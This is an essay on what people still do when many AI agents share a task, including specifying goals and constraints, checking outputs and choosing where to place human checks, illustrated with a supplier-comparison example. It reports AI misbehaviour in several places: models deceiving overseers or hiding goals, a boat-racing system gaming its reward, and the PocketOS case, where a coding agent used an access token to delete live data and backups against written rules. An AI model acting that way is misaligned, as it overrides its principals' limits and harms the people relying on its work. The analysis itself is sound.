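# Human roles in work done by many AI agents: specifying, overseeing, evaluating and combining

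## What is left for people to do when many AI agents share the work?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person telling it each step. A simple chatbot returns one answer to one question, whereas an agent can search, read the results, search again, run a calculation, write a file and stop when it judges the task complete. The model cannot do this alone. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", roughly the software around the model that supplies its tools, information and resources.

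Large tasks often go to several agents at once. Usually one of them, the orchestrator, divides the task, hands the parts to other agents and collects the results. The workflow is the full sequence of steps, done by people or agents, that turns a request into a finished result. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, uses "workflow" more narrowly, for systems in which code written in advance determines the steps. The broader sense suits questions about human work better because it includes any steps that people do along the way.

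Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a research tool the company built in 2025. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and might otherwise lose the plan. It then creates subagents, which research different parts of the question in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent reviews these and either creates more subagents or writes the report. A last agent adds the citations. On Anthropic's own tests, the group beat a single agent by 90.2%, though systems of this kind use about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat.

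Those models are now several generations old, but the arrangement is still in use. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes running a small software business with one orchestrator per project. The orchestrator opens a separate agent for each bug or feature rather than building anything itself, and it is Groth's main point of contact.

### The jobs around the agents

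Somebody has to specify what the agents should produce, what they must not do and what counts as done. Oversight means watching the work in progress and stepping in when needed. Somebody also has to evaluate the output, which means judging how good it is, including on qualities that the specification left out. Evaluation goes further than verification, which only checks whether the output meets its specification.

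The agents' outputs also have to be combined into one result, which is called recombination. If several agents attempted the same task, this is aggregation, which produces a single answer by voting, selecting or merging. If they did different subtasks, it is reassembly, which joins the pieces into a working whole. Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction at the stage where the work is divided, between "voting" (running one task several times) and "sectioning" (splitting a task into independent parts).

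Finally, a person answers for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats this as part of what delegation means. Delegation goes beyond decomposition, which only divides a task into parts, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so makes someone accountable for the outcome.

Agents already do a share of nearly all this work. An orchestrator writes specifications for its subagents and merges what they return. Anthropic had a language model grade its research tool's reports on accuracy, completeness, source quality and other criteria. Human testers still noticed a problem that the automated tests had missed, which was that early agents kept choosing web pages written to rank well in search engines over lower-ranked authoritative sources such as academic papers. The engineers then added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions,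 which helped. So these jobs are human only in the sense that people have always done them, and how much of each a person must keep is still an open question.

### Forty suppliers

Suppose an analyst at a manufacturing company must deliver a report comparing 40 suppliers of a component. The head of purchasing will use it to decide where to place a large order. The analyst gives the job to an orchestrator, which assigns one agent to each supplier and has other agents write up the findings.

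The analyst starts by asking the agents to compare several suppliers on price, delivery and reliability. This leaves out the order size and whether the price should include shipping. Reliability could refer to a supplier's record of late deliveries or its risk of bankruptcy. The analyst settles the ambiguities that come to mind and requires a source and date for every figure. The analyst also forbids the agents to contact suppliers, because the company does not want the market to know it is looking. These instructions form the specification, and the agents have to guess anything the analyst forgot to include.

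The orchestrator turns the instruction into forty assignments. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, and that without these the agents duplicate work or leave gaps. The assignments are therefore a second layer of specification, written by a machine, which the analyst may never read.

Oversight begins once the agents are running. One agent cannot get past a login page. Another finds that its supplier has just merged with a different firm on the list, which is being researched separately by another agent. A third finds no public price and drafts an email asking for a quote. Anthropic notes that agents can pause for a person when something blocks them, and the login page may well trigger such a pause. The email is more dangerous, because an agent that has lost track of the prohibition would see writing to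 the supplier as progress and have no reason to stop and ask.

Reassembly fails when the forty profiles are combined, because one agent recorded list prices before tax and another recorded them after tax. Each profile is accurate, but the combined price column is misleading. Aggregation arises where the orchestrator had three agents independently rate the risk of one firm whose finances were unclear. Two rated it low and one rated it high. A majority vote gives "low", but the dissenting agent may have found a court filing that the other two never opened, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the majority rating or examine the basis for each one.

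The writing agents turn the profiles into a table, a discussion and a summary, which go to the analyst as a draft. Much of the verification is mechanical, such as checking that all forty suppliers are included, that each figure has a source, and that the source contains the figure. An agent can do a good deal of this. But a draft could pass all these checks and still be poor. It might rely too heavily on the suppliers' own marketing pages, or hedge so much that the head of purchasing cannot choose. Noticing these faults is evaluation, and it depends on knowing what the report is for.

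The analyst then sends the report under their own name. If the company signs a contract and the supplier collapses in March, the head of purchasing will hold the analyst responsible, not the orchestrator. Holding someone responsible for a result makes sense when they had a real chance to shape it. Without that chance, they are in what the DeepMind researchers call a "moral crumple zone", which The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* explains as a position in which people lack real control over outcomes and are there to absorb the liability. An analyst with one hour to read forty profiles is nearly in that position. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is close to normal, since the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to carry it out.

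### The principal-agent problem

Economists had a theory of this problem long before there were AI agents. A principal delegates a task to an agent, meaning anyone who acts on another's behalf, but cannot see everything the agent does or knows and cannot assume that the agent wants the same thing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to AI. Hidden action, which economists call moral hazard, arises when, for example, an employer cannot observe an employee's effort. Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises when a used-car seller knows about a faulty gearbox and the buyer does not. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the actual outcome. The analyst faces both hidden action and hidden information, not knowing which pages an agent skipped or whether the underlying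 model reads balance sheets badly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that the agent also lacks information, because it cannot see what the analyst left unsaid.

Researchers disagree about how far AI agents "want" something else. Rauba and colleagues emphasise experiments in which models deceived their overseers or covertly pursued goals of their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge similar results but think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and that the more common problem is an objective that someone stated badly or that the system satisfies through a loophole. This milder problem is enough to cause errors in the supplier report, because an agent told to fill every cell of a table may fill one with a guess. Moore (2026), in *Stop Babysitting Your AI Agents*, summarises a study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft who found 6,623 reports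 of agent failures among 163,487 Reddit posts and surveyed 73 experienced users. Their main observation was that an agent can complete a task and still violate the user's expectations about how to do it. Reddit complaints give a reasonable picture of such failures, though they are a poor guide to how often they happen.

The textbook remedy with human delegates is to pay for outcomes. In an example Rauba and colleagues work through, the owner of a gold mine cannot see whether a miner works hard, but a bonus for finding gold raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433 without anyone watching the miner. It is much less clear what could serve as the bonus for an AI agent, which, as Lattimer and colleagues note, does not share human incentives and motivations. Rauba and colleagues think the designers of these systems can still borrow from economics, for instance through better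 screening and monitoring. Unlike the bonus, though, those remedies require somebody's attention.

### How AI agents differ from human staff

In some respects an AI agent is easier to delegate to than a person. Schneier and Sanders (2026) observe in *AI & Humans* that a manager can enlist as many agents as the task needs and set them to work at once, with no hiring or training. They see the hard part as giving each agent something useful and complementary to do. Lattimer and colleagues add that people can roll an agent back to an earlier point, replay it, or fork it to try an alternative. If the analyst realises on Thursday that "reliability" should have meant late deliveries, all forty agents can start again with the corrected instruction, which human researchers would probably object to doing.

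But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave estimation questions to 15 openly available models and measured how closely the errors of separate answers moved together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (lockstep). The score was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for two answers from different models, so mixing models helps, but only somewhat. Combining the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy.

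These models were small by current standards, but the pattern does not seem limited to small models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known commercial models, now superseded, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This gives little reason to expect that better models alone will solve the problem.

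The analyst may find a misunderstanding harder to spot when forty copies of one model do the work instead of forty people. The copies may all misread "delivery time" in the same way, which would leave the table looking consistent, whereas people who misunderstood the term would do so in various ways and produce visible inconsistencies.

### What now limits the result?

Carrying out the steps of a task used to take most of the time and money, but in some workplaces it no longer does. Agents at OpenAI now work more hours than the researchers who direct them. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, just reading everything their agents produce would take half the working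 week.

The amount of work left for people does not rise or fall in proportion to the work agents do. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, interprets the Anthropic study using an old idea from safety research, that automation changes the nature of human work and does not simply reduce the amount. Hochstein also notes that the study finds agents spending more time waiting for people than working, but never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a good objection, because an idle agent costs little, and the analyst's company gains nothing from keeping forty agents busy if the report recommends the wrong supplier.

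The scarce human contribution also varies. Groth's agents made more changes to one application in two weeks than Groth had in five years, and Groth was the bottleneck both before and after adopting orchestrators. Before, part of the problem was having to copy bug reports from one agent to another and remember which agent was working on which part of the code. An orchestrator could take over those tasks. In security work, the constraint was dealing with what had been found. Moore (2026), in *Every Agentic AI Teams Needs a Critic, Skeptic, Objector, and Curmudgeon*, describes an Anthropic project that scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs and flagged tens of thousands of possible flaws, which people then had to confirm, rank, report and get fixed. In mathematics, the way the agents were organised mattered a great deal. On 23 hard problems, Lattimer and colleagues raised one model's success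 rate from 35% with agents working independently to 78% with an organisation they had designed in phases.

Now that execution takes people little effort, the question is which human work limits the result. The analyst has perhaps six hours for the supplier report, and could spend them defining reliability more precisely, watching the agents run, checking a sample of the prices or rereading the final draft. These choices would produce four different reports, and it is not obvious which would be the best.

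## What must a person specify, and why can it not all be written down?

If the analyst defines reliability precisely before the agents start, they won't repeat the mistake in forty profiles. That definition is only part of a usable specification, which has five parts. The goal is the result the person wants and its purpose. Constraints rule out certain results and methods. Permissions list the systems an agent may use and what it may do in them. An acceptance test determines when the work is finished, and an instruction tells the agent when to stop and ask.

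The analyst's first attempt is one sentence: "Do a thorough comparison of these suppliers on price, delivery and reliability." It has half a goal and none of the other parts. A better version might read:

| Part | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Rank the 40 listed suppliers for an order of 20,000 units, due at our plant by 1 June, so that the head of purchasing can choose one. "Reliability" means the share of late deliveries over the past two years. |
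| Constraints | Give prices in euros, before tax and with shipping included. Nobody outside the company may learn that we are looking. |
| Permissions | You may search the public web and read the purchasing folder. You may write only in the report folder. You may not send messages, submit forms or open accounts. |
| Acceptance test | All 40 suppliers appear. Every figure has a source from the past twelve months, and a second agent has opened the source and found the figure there. "Not found" counts as an answer. |
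| When to stop and ask | Ask if two suppliers have merged, if more than five have no public price, or if a step needs a permission that is not on this list. |

The line about secrecy covers emails to a supplier and also the enquiry form and chat window on the supplier's website, which a rule against emails would not have covered.

A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, because the work tends to look fine instead of being visibly unfinished. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio, and removed or blurred one kind of information at a time. Over 20,160 runs with five models, agents with full instructions completed 77% of tasks and respected the constraints in nearly 99% of runs. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 14%, partly because some agents paused to ask a question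 that went unanswered. When the constraints were missing, agents still completed 77.5% of tasks, but they stayed within the unstated limits in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both. The experimenters had planted tools that reached protected data or went beyond the task, so everyday work would probably produce fewer breaches.

Vague references also cause mistakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of simulated maintenance job, such as deleting an old branch of code, with each request worded in 32 ways. When the agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time if the request named the exact object, but less than 9% of the time if it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Vagueness about the action itself did less damage, lowering the rate from 51% to 29%. The study used mostly small models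 and switched off all confirmation prompts, so we can infer little from these percentages about today's best agents. But the larger effect of vague references still gives the analyst a good reason to spend the first few minutes making sure that each of the forty names picks out one company.

### Why contracts have gaps

The improved specification still doesn't cover a supplier that is under investigation for bribery, one whose factory burned down last week, or one owned by the brother of the head of purchasing. Economists and lawyers would expect such gaps. In theory, two parties could sign a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why people routinely cannot write one, and argue that the objectives people give to AI systems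 remain incomplete for much the same reasons.

Instructions are incomplete partly because people cannot foresee everything. Even the contingencies they could foresee take time to think through and draft, and at some point adding another clause takes more work than it would save. Other terms cannot be enforced because nobody can describe or check them well enough. The analyst can demand a source for every figure, but a demand for "good judgement about sources" is too vague to check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, yet neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

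Human contracts work anyway, because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone who earns a fee for each box carried across a room. A vase appears in the way, and the contract does not mention vases. The worker walks around it because breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or at least embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase.

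Contract theory also covers who should decide matters that the contract leaves out. In the models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, this authority should go to the party whose decisions on those matters affect the joint result more. The analyst's instruction on when to stop and ask divides authority in this way on a small scale, leaving the wording of a profile to the agent but reserving the treatment of a merger for the analyst.

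Real instructions to agents are about as incomplete as the theory suggests. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the project turned out to need.

### What happens to the work nobody measures

Tightening an acceptance test can make the result worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in 1991, using a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

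Suppose a research agent divides its effort between *x*, finding a sourced figure for each cell of the table, and *y*, working out whether the source deserves belief. The test counts only *x*. If each unit of *x* earns a reward *b*, and effort costs *C*(*x* + *y*) however the agent divides it, the agent's payoff is

*b·x* − *C*(*x* + *y*).

Moving one unit of effort from *y* to *x* takes no extra effort and raises the agent's reward by *b*, so for any *b* above zero, the agent puts nothing into *y*. Suppose the report is worth *x* times *y*, since figures are useless if their sources are bad. With ten units of effort, an even split produces a report worth 25. Putting all ten into *x* gets the best test score but produces a report worth nothing. A bigger reward makes the agent work harder on *x* without increasing its effort on *y*.

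In this example, the best value of *b* is therefore zero, provided the agent will do a fair amount of work for a flat salary. An agent on a salary gains nothing by neglecting *y* and may as well divide its time as the employer asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount Holmström and Milgrom's example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Such pay shifts lessons towards test practice and away from creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better even though the scores are easy to measure. In less extreme cases, the employer should keep some reward for the measured task but make it weaker than it could be.

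An AI agent draws no salary, but training rewards and acceptance tests play the part of *b*. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that pass a check, and Ji and colleagues think that rewards for completing tasks favour agents that act when they should hesitate. Within a single job, an agent that can run the acceptance test will usually revise its work until the test passes. Two reports with equal *x* get the same result, however much they differ in *y*. The agent therefore has no incentive to improve *y*, and it has an incentive to neglect *y* whenever *y* uses time or computing power that *x* could use. It can pass the test and miss the test's purpose without intending to cheat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by circling the targets and never finished the race.

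Almost any request carries unstated requirements, even if it sounds like a single task. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a request to get coffee also means not hurting anyone in the break room. The analyst cannot list all these requirements, but can reduce the agent's incentive to violate them to complete the stated task. For example, accepting "not found" as an answer gives the agent less reason to guess.

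### Preferences that appear with the draft

Some gaps exist because the person does not yet know what they want. Suppose the head of purchasing sees a first ranking of suppliers and notices that the top three all ship through the same port. Splitting the order between two firms in different regions now seems wiser. The analyst could have asked about this beforehand, but probably neither of them would have thought of it.

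When better information is on its way, the parties to a contract may do well to leave it incomplete on purpose and settle the rest later, which contract theorists call planned renegotiation. Liu and colleagues describe a similar process for agents. The user starts with a partial and perhaps mistaken idea of what the task requires, sees a consequence of the delivered work, and revises the instruction. In their 100 records, the project contained enough information to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The rest had to come from elsewhere, most likely from the user.

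Tomašev and colleagues expect this wherever success is a matter of preference. Their example is "design a compelling logo", which they think needs a person to supply the values, as well as several rounds of feedback. The supplier report is less subjective than a logo, but the analyst can use the same method with little effort by asking for three profiles and a mock ranking before releasing all forty agents. The analyst would probably learn more from an hour spent looking at those than from another hour spent on the wording of the specification.

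### Dividing a task until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues also offer a rule for writing specifications, called contract-first decomposition. A delegator may hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task until every part can be checked by an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026) applies the idea to whole agent platforms and concludes that, before the work begins, people should decide how to demonstrate its completion.

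"Assess how reliable supplier 17 is" fails the rule because no one could tell whether an agent had done it correctly. The analyst might divide the task into finding the share of late deliveries in the company's own records, the latest credit rating, and any insolvency filings in the public register. A second agent can look up the first two answers. The third is harder to check because failing to find a filing does not prove there is none, so the analyst divides it further. The agent must search one named register under the supplier's registered name and save the results page, which gives that part a definite check.

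Before assigning each part, the delegator should also write down the agent's role, the limits on its resources, how often it must report progress, and what proof of ability it must show. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to allow renegotiation when outside events intervene. They accept that delegators should skip the whole procedure for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks, because the paperwork would take more effort than the task is worth.

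The rule is a design proposal, and it seems most useful for factual work. It makes the analyst notice early which parts nobody can check. But dividing "is this supplier worth the risk?" more finely produces checkable facts without settling the original judgement. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by letting the delegator assign some parts to people. The whole can also fail even though every part passes, as happened with the price column that mixed figures before and after tax. The multitask result applies here too. If a specification consists entirely of checkable parts, the agents put all their effort into those parts and none into whatever the division left out. The analyst still needs to set aside time to read the report as a buyer would.

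### How much depends on who writes the instructions

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) measured how much results vary when people with the same goal instruct the same kind of agent. Participants wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy and one to sell a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide, and got nothing if they failed to agree. Participants earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 their agents won on average. They could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions. Other participants bargained in person under the same rules.

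Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though everyone had the same aim and the same technology. Participants' characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports 299 participants with agents and 304 without, and attributes about 73% of the variation to who wrote the instructions. eLLMo has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells simulated shoppers built from written instructions, but its figure is consistent with the researchers' own.

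Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective. They call the corresponding danger "specification hazard". A person has no bonus to offer an agent, and so depends on it to interpret an incomplete instruction correctly.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a larger contest in which entrants wrote instructions for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions tended to do better. Walsh, summarising the contest for MIT Sloan, writes that aggressive agents sometimes won good terms but reached deadlock more often.

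The quality of the model also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long market in which agents traded employees' belongings, the stronger of two models earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase, according to Practical Ecommerce. Both results can be true if the advantage comes from having a stronger model than the other side. Bargaining may exaggerate the effect of instructions, because tone and opening offers affect the price directly. Style matters much less when an agent looks up a supplier's credit rating, so the 63% should not be applied to the analyst's report.

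### What PocketOS lost

Writing down a limit does not enforce it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. In April 2026, the software company PocketOS suffered much greater losses when a written limit also failed.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes what happened when the company used the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent decided, without consulting anyone, to fix the problem by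 deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live customer data and the recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote that some customers could not run their businesses without the software.

Ji and colleagues interpret the case as an underspecified instruction, since the user meant the work to stay in the staging environment but nothing in the instruction enforced that. This is only part of the explanation, because some relevant limits did exist in writing. Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, reported that the agent afterwards listed the specific safety rules it had broken. The agent could break them because it had found an access token, a kind of digital key. According to The Verge, the owners had not realised the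 token allowed that kind of access. The Verge also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot's own account, and says the company eventually recovered the data.

The constraint was stated in words, but the system's permissions allowed the agent to violate it. More careful wording might have helped, but a token that worked only in the staging environment would have made this deletion impossible. Users also cannot count on agents to become more careful when the stakes rise. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared or live systems.

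Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an external email. The analyst should therefore not rely on the sentence forbidding messages to suppliers. It is safer to give the agents no email account.

### Can better models fill the gaps?

A good human assistant often works out what the boss meant by a sloppy request. If models keep improving, they might do the same, and the specification could shrink to a sentence. Today's language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of the customs that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot lacked, so most would probably avoid the vase. In Project Deal, the model interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade, so they didn't have to draft a specification alone.

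Liu and colleagues tested the idea with 64 software and research tasks. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files, records or test runs, but the opening instruction covered at most two. In one example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks the agent to "add a retry module to pay again". The logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

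Eight leading models succeeded on 61% to 83% of tasks when all five requirements were written down. With the partial instruction, each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, and the best model succeeded on only 28% of tasks. Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when they followed it literally. A separate planning phase did not raise any model's success rate.

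Missing information did not cause most of the failures. In 21 of 100 failed attempts that the researchers audited, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but then changed nothing. When the simulated user complained about a consequence, such as a double charge, agents often fixed that instance but left the underlying rule broken. The supplier report is more like research than software, and the models did worse on research because broken code tends to fail when someone runs it, whereas an agent has to find an unstated research requirement in the records.

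These tasks were a harsher test than ordinary requests, since 39% of the opening instructions contained none of the five requirements. The comparison also left out Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-6 series, which may do better. Developers can also train models to ask questions. After training with the method in *CLEAT* (2026), an agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions in one test.

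But asking helps only when the agent notices that something is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated how success rates would change if every question their agents asked had received a full answer. The rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal because the agent can carry on as if the instruction were complete.

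So the counter-view is about half right. Better models should find for themselves the part of the specification that is available in their surroundings, and present results leave plenty of room for improvement there. A better model could discover from the company's old purchase orders that the firm always compares prices with shipping included. But if the company decided in a corridor conversation to keep its search quiet, no model could discover that, so the analyst has to write it down.

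## At which points in the work should a person check?

Even with a good specification, the analyst has to decide when to check the work. For each supplier, an agent finds the right company and its documents, extracts the figures, converts them to euros before tax and writes the profile. The analyst could check after each step or read only the finished profile. Frequent checks take time, but if the analyst checks only at the end, a mistake in the first step can spoil the other three before anyone notices.

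Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat the choice of where a person should check as a problem of minimising human time. In their model, a person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the output unchecked to another AI step. An AI chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which every step except the last is automated, so a person checks only the final output. If that output fails, the AI repeats the whole chain until an attempt succeeds.

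Suppose the AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on up to *q*ₙ, and a person needs time *t* to instruct the AI and check the last step. An attempt succeeds only if every step does. If failures are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate probabilities, and the average number of attempts is one divided by that product. The expected human time is therefore

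*t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

If each of the analyst's four steps succeeds 90% of the time, a whole profile comes out right in 66% of attempts. If each check takes five minutes and failed work is redone and checked again, checking only the finished profile takes an average of 5 ÷ 0.66, or 7.6, minutes of the analyst's time. Checking after every step takes 4 × 5 ÷ 0.9, or 22, minutes. For forty suppliers, the analyst would need about five hours to check only the finished profiles and nearly fifteen to check every step, and has six hours available.

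### Giving AI a step that a person does better

It seems natural to give each step to whoever does it faster. Demirer and colleagues show why this can be wrong with an example of three steps, whose times we can read as minutes:

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected human time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
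| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. If the AI does all three in a chain, the work takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, on average. The chain is faster even though the AI fails in about three attempts out of four, because each failed attempt takes the person only four minutes to check.

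Surprisingly, the work goes faster if the AI does the second step, even though a person can do that step in about half the time it takes to get a good result from the AI. Chaining only the second and third steps would be a mistake, since the pair would take 14.8 minutes instead of 10.4. But the AI also does the first step reliably, and that step takes a person 25 minutes either to do or to check. Someone has to spend those 25 minutes if a person does the second step, because that breaks the chain, and nobody does if the AI does it. Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the person's advantage at a step is, provided the steps on either side take the right amounts of time and have the right success rates.

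### The same steps in a different order

The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and the AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and the AI succeeds at it 30% of the time.

If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan is for the person to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. An easy step done by AI takes 6 ÷ 0.7, or 8.6 minutes, which is slightly longer than by hand. Chaining an easy step with a hard one takes at least 16.7 minutes, compared with 14 by hand. If the two easy steps come first, the AI can do them as a chain in 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. Changing only the order of the steps therefore cuts the total to 24.2 minutes and lets the AI do half of them.

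The order of the steps is often fixed. For example, the agent has to find a supplier's figures before it can write the profile. But suppose the analyst phones a colleague at the factory about each supplier, between the agent's search and its write-up. If the analyst made the calls first, the agent's two steps would be consecutive, which might mean one fewer check per supplier.

With many steps there are too many arrangements to compare one by one, but a computer can find the best one quickly. It goes through the steps in order and finds the best way to complete the work up to each one, either by doing that step by hand or by ending a chain there, which may have begun at any earlier step. Few people know their agents' success rates well enough to run this calculation. A rougher rule is to extend a chain while its chance of success stays high enough, then check and start another. Demirer and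 colleagues show that this rule is approximately optimal when every check takes the same time.

### Gains that arrive in jumps

Improvements in AI can have little effect for a long time and then a large one. Demirer and colleagues take the second and third steps from the table and vary the AI's quality from 0 to 1. The probability of success is equal to that quality for the easier step, and to that quality raised to the eleventh power for the harder one.

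Below a quality of 0.5, the person does both steps in 14 minutes, so improving the AI saves no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easier step, and the total falls slowly to 10.3 minutes. Above that, the best plan is to chain both steps, and the total drops to 4 minutes when the AI is perfect. The last 0.08 of quality saves more time than the previous 0.42. An improvement of 0.01 saves about three seconds just below 0.92 and well over a minute just above it. A company that tested its workflow at 0.9 could easily conclude that better models were not worth paying for.

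### Do people use AI in chains?

If people save time by chaining, AI use should cluster in neighbouring steps. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in two datasets. The first was O\*NET, an American database that breaks 872 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They combined it with Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot Claude, which indicate which tasks people already give to AI. The second was a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and after-sales service, whose steps practitioners had written down in order.

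AI-executed steps clustered only slightly. Runs of consecutive AI-executed steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, which gave 1.09 for the processes. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task just before or after it did. This difference fell to about 5 points when the researchers compared similar occupations or similar kinds of task, and tasks two places away then made no clear difference.

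Evidence is mixed on whether people use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. Demirer and colleagues reported this effect for jobs in the abstract of their February 2026 version. In the October version, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero for occupations but clear for business processes. But the process data don't record AI use, so the researchers matched each step to the most similar O\*NET task, and only 15% of steps had a close enough match. The estimated effect was always negative, but its size varied several-fold depending on how close a match they required.

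O\*NET also doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. This could have created the clusters artificially, because a language model might put tasks on similar topics side by side, and people tend to use AI for similar topics. To test the method, the researchers shuffled 345 documented business processes and asked the model to restore their order. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs the right way round, against 50% by chance, and recovered the whole sequence 24% of the time. It did about as well on neighbouring pairs in records of what organisations had actually done, such as collecting traffic fines and treating sepsis. The model's ordering is therefore informative but contains many errors. The business processes, whose order came from practitioners, also show clustering.

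These data don't record where anyone checked. People who have opened a chatbot for one step may keep using it for the next, which would produce clusters even if they read every output. The results fit the chaining model, but they are weak evidence that the clusters arise because people want to check less often.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that failures are independent, that the final check catches all of them, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Each assumption affects where the analyst should check.

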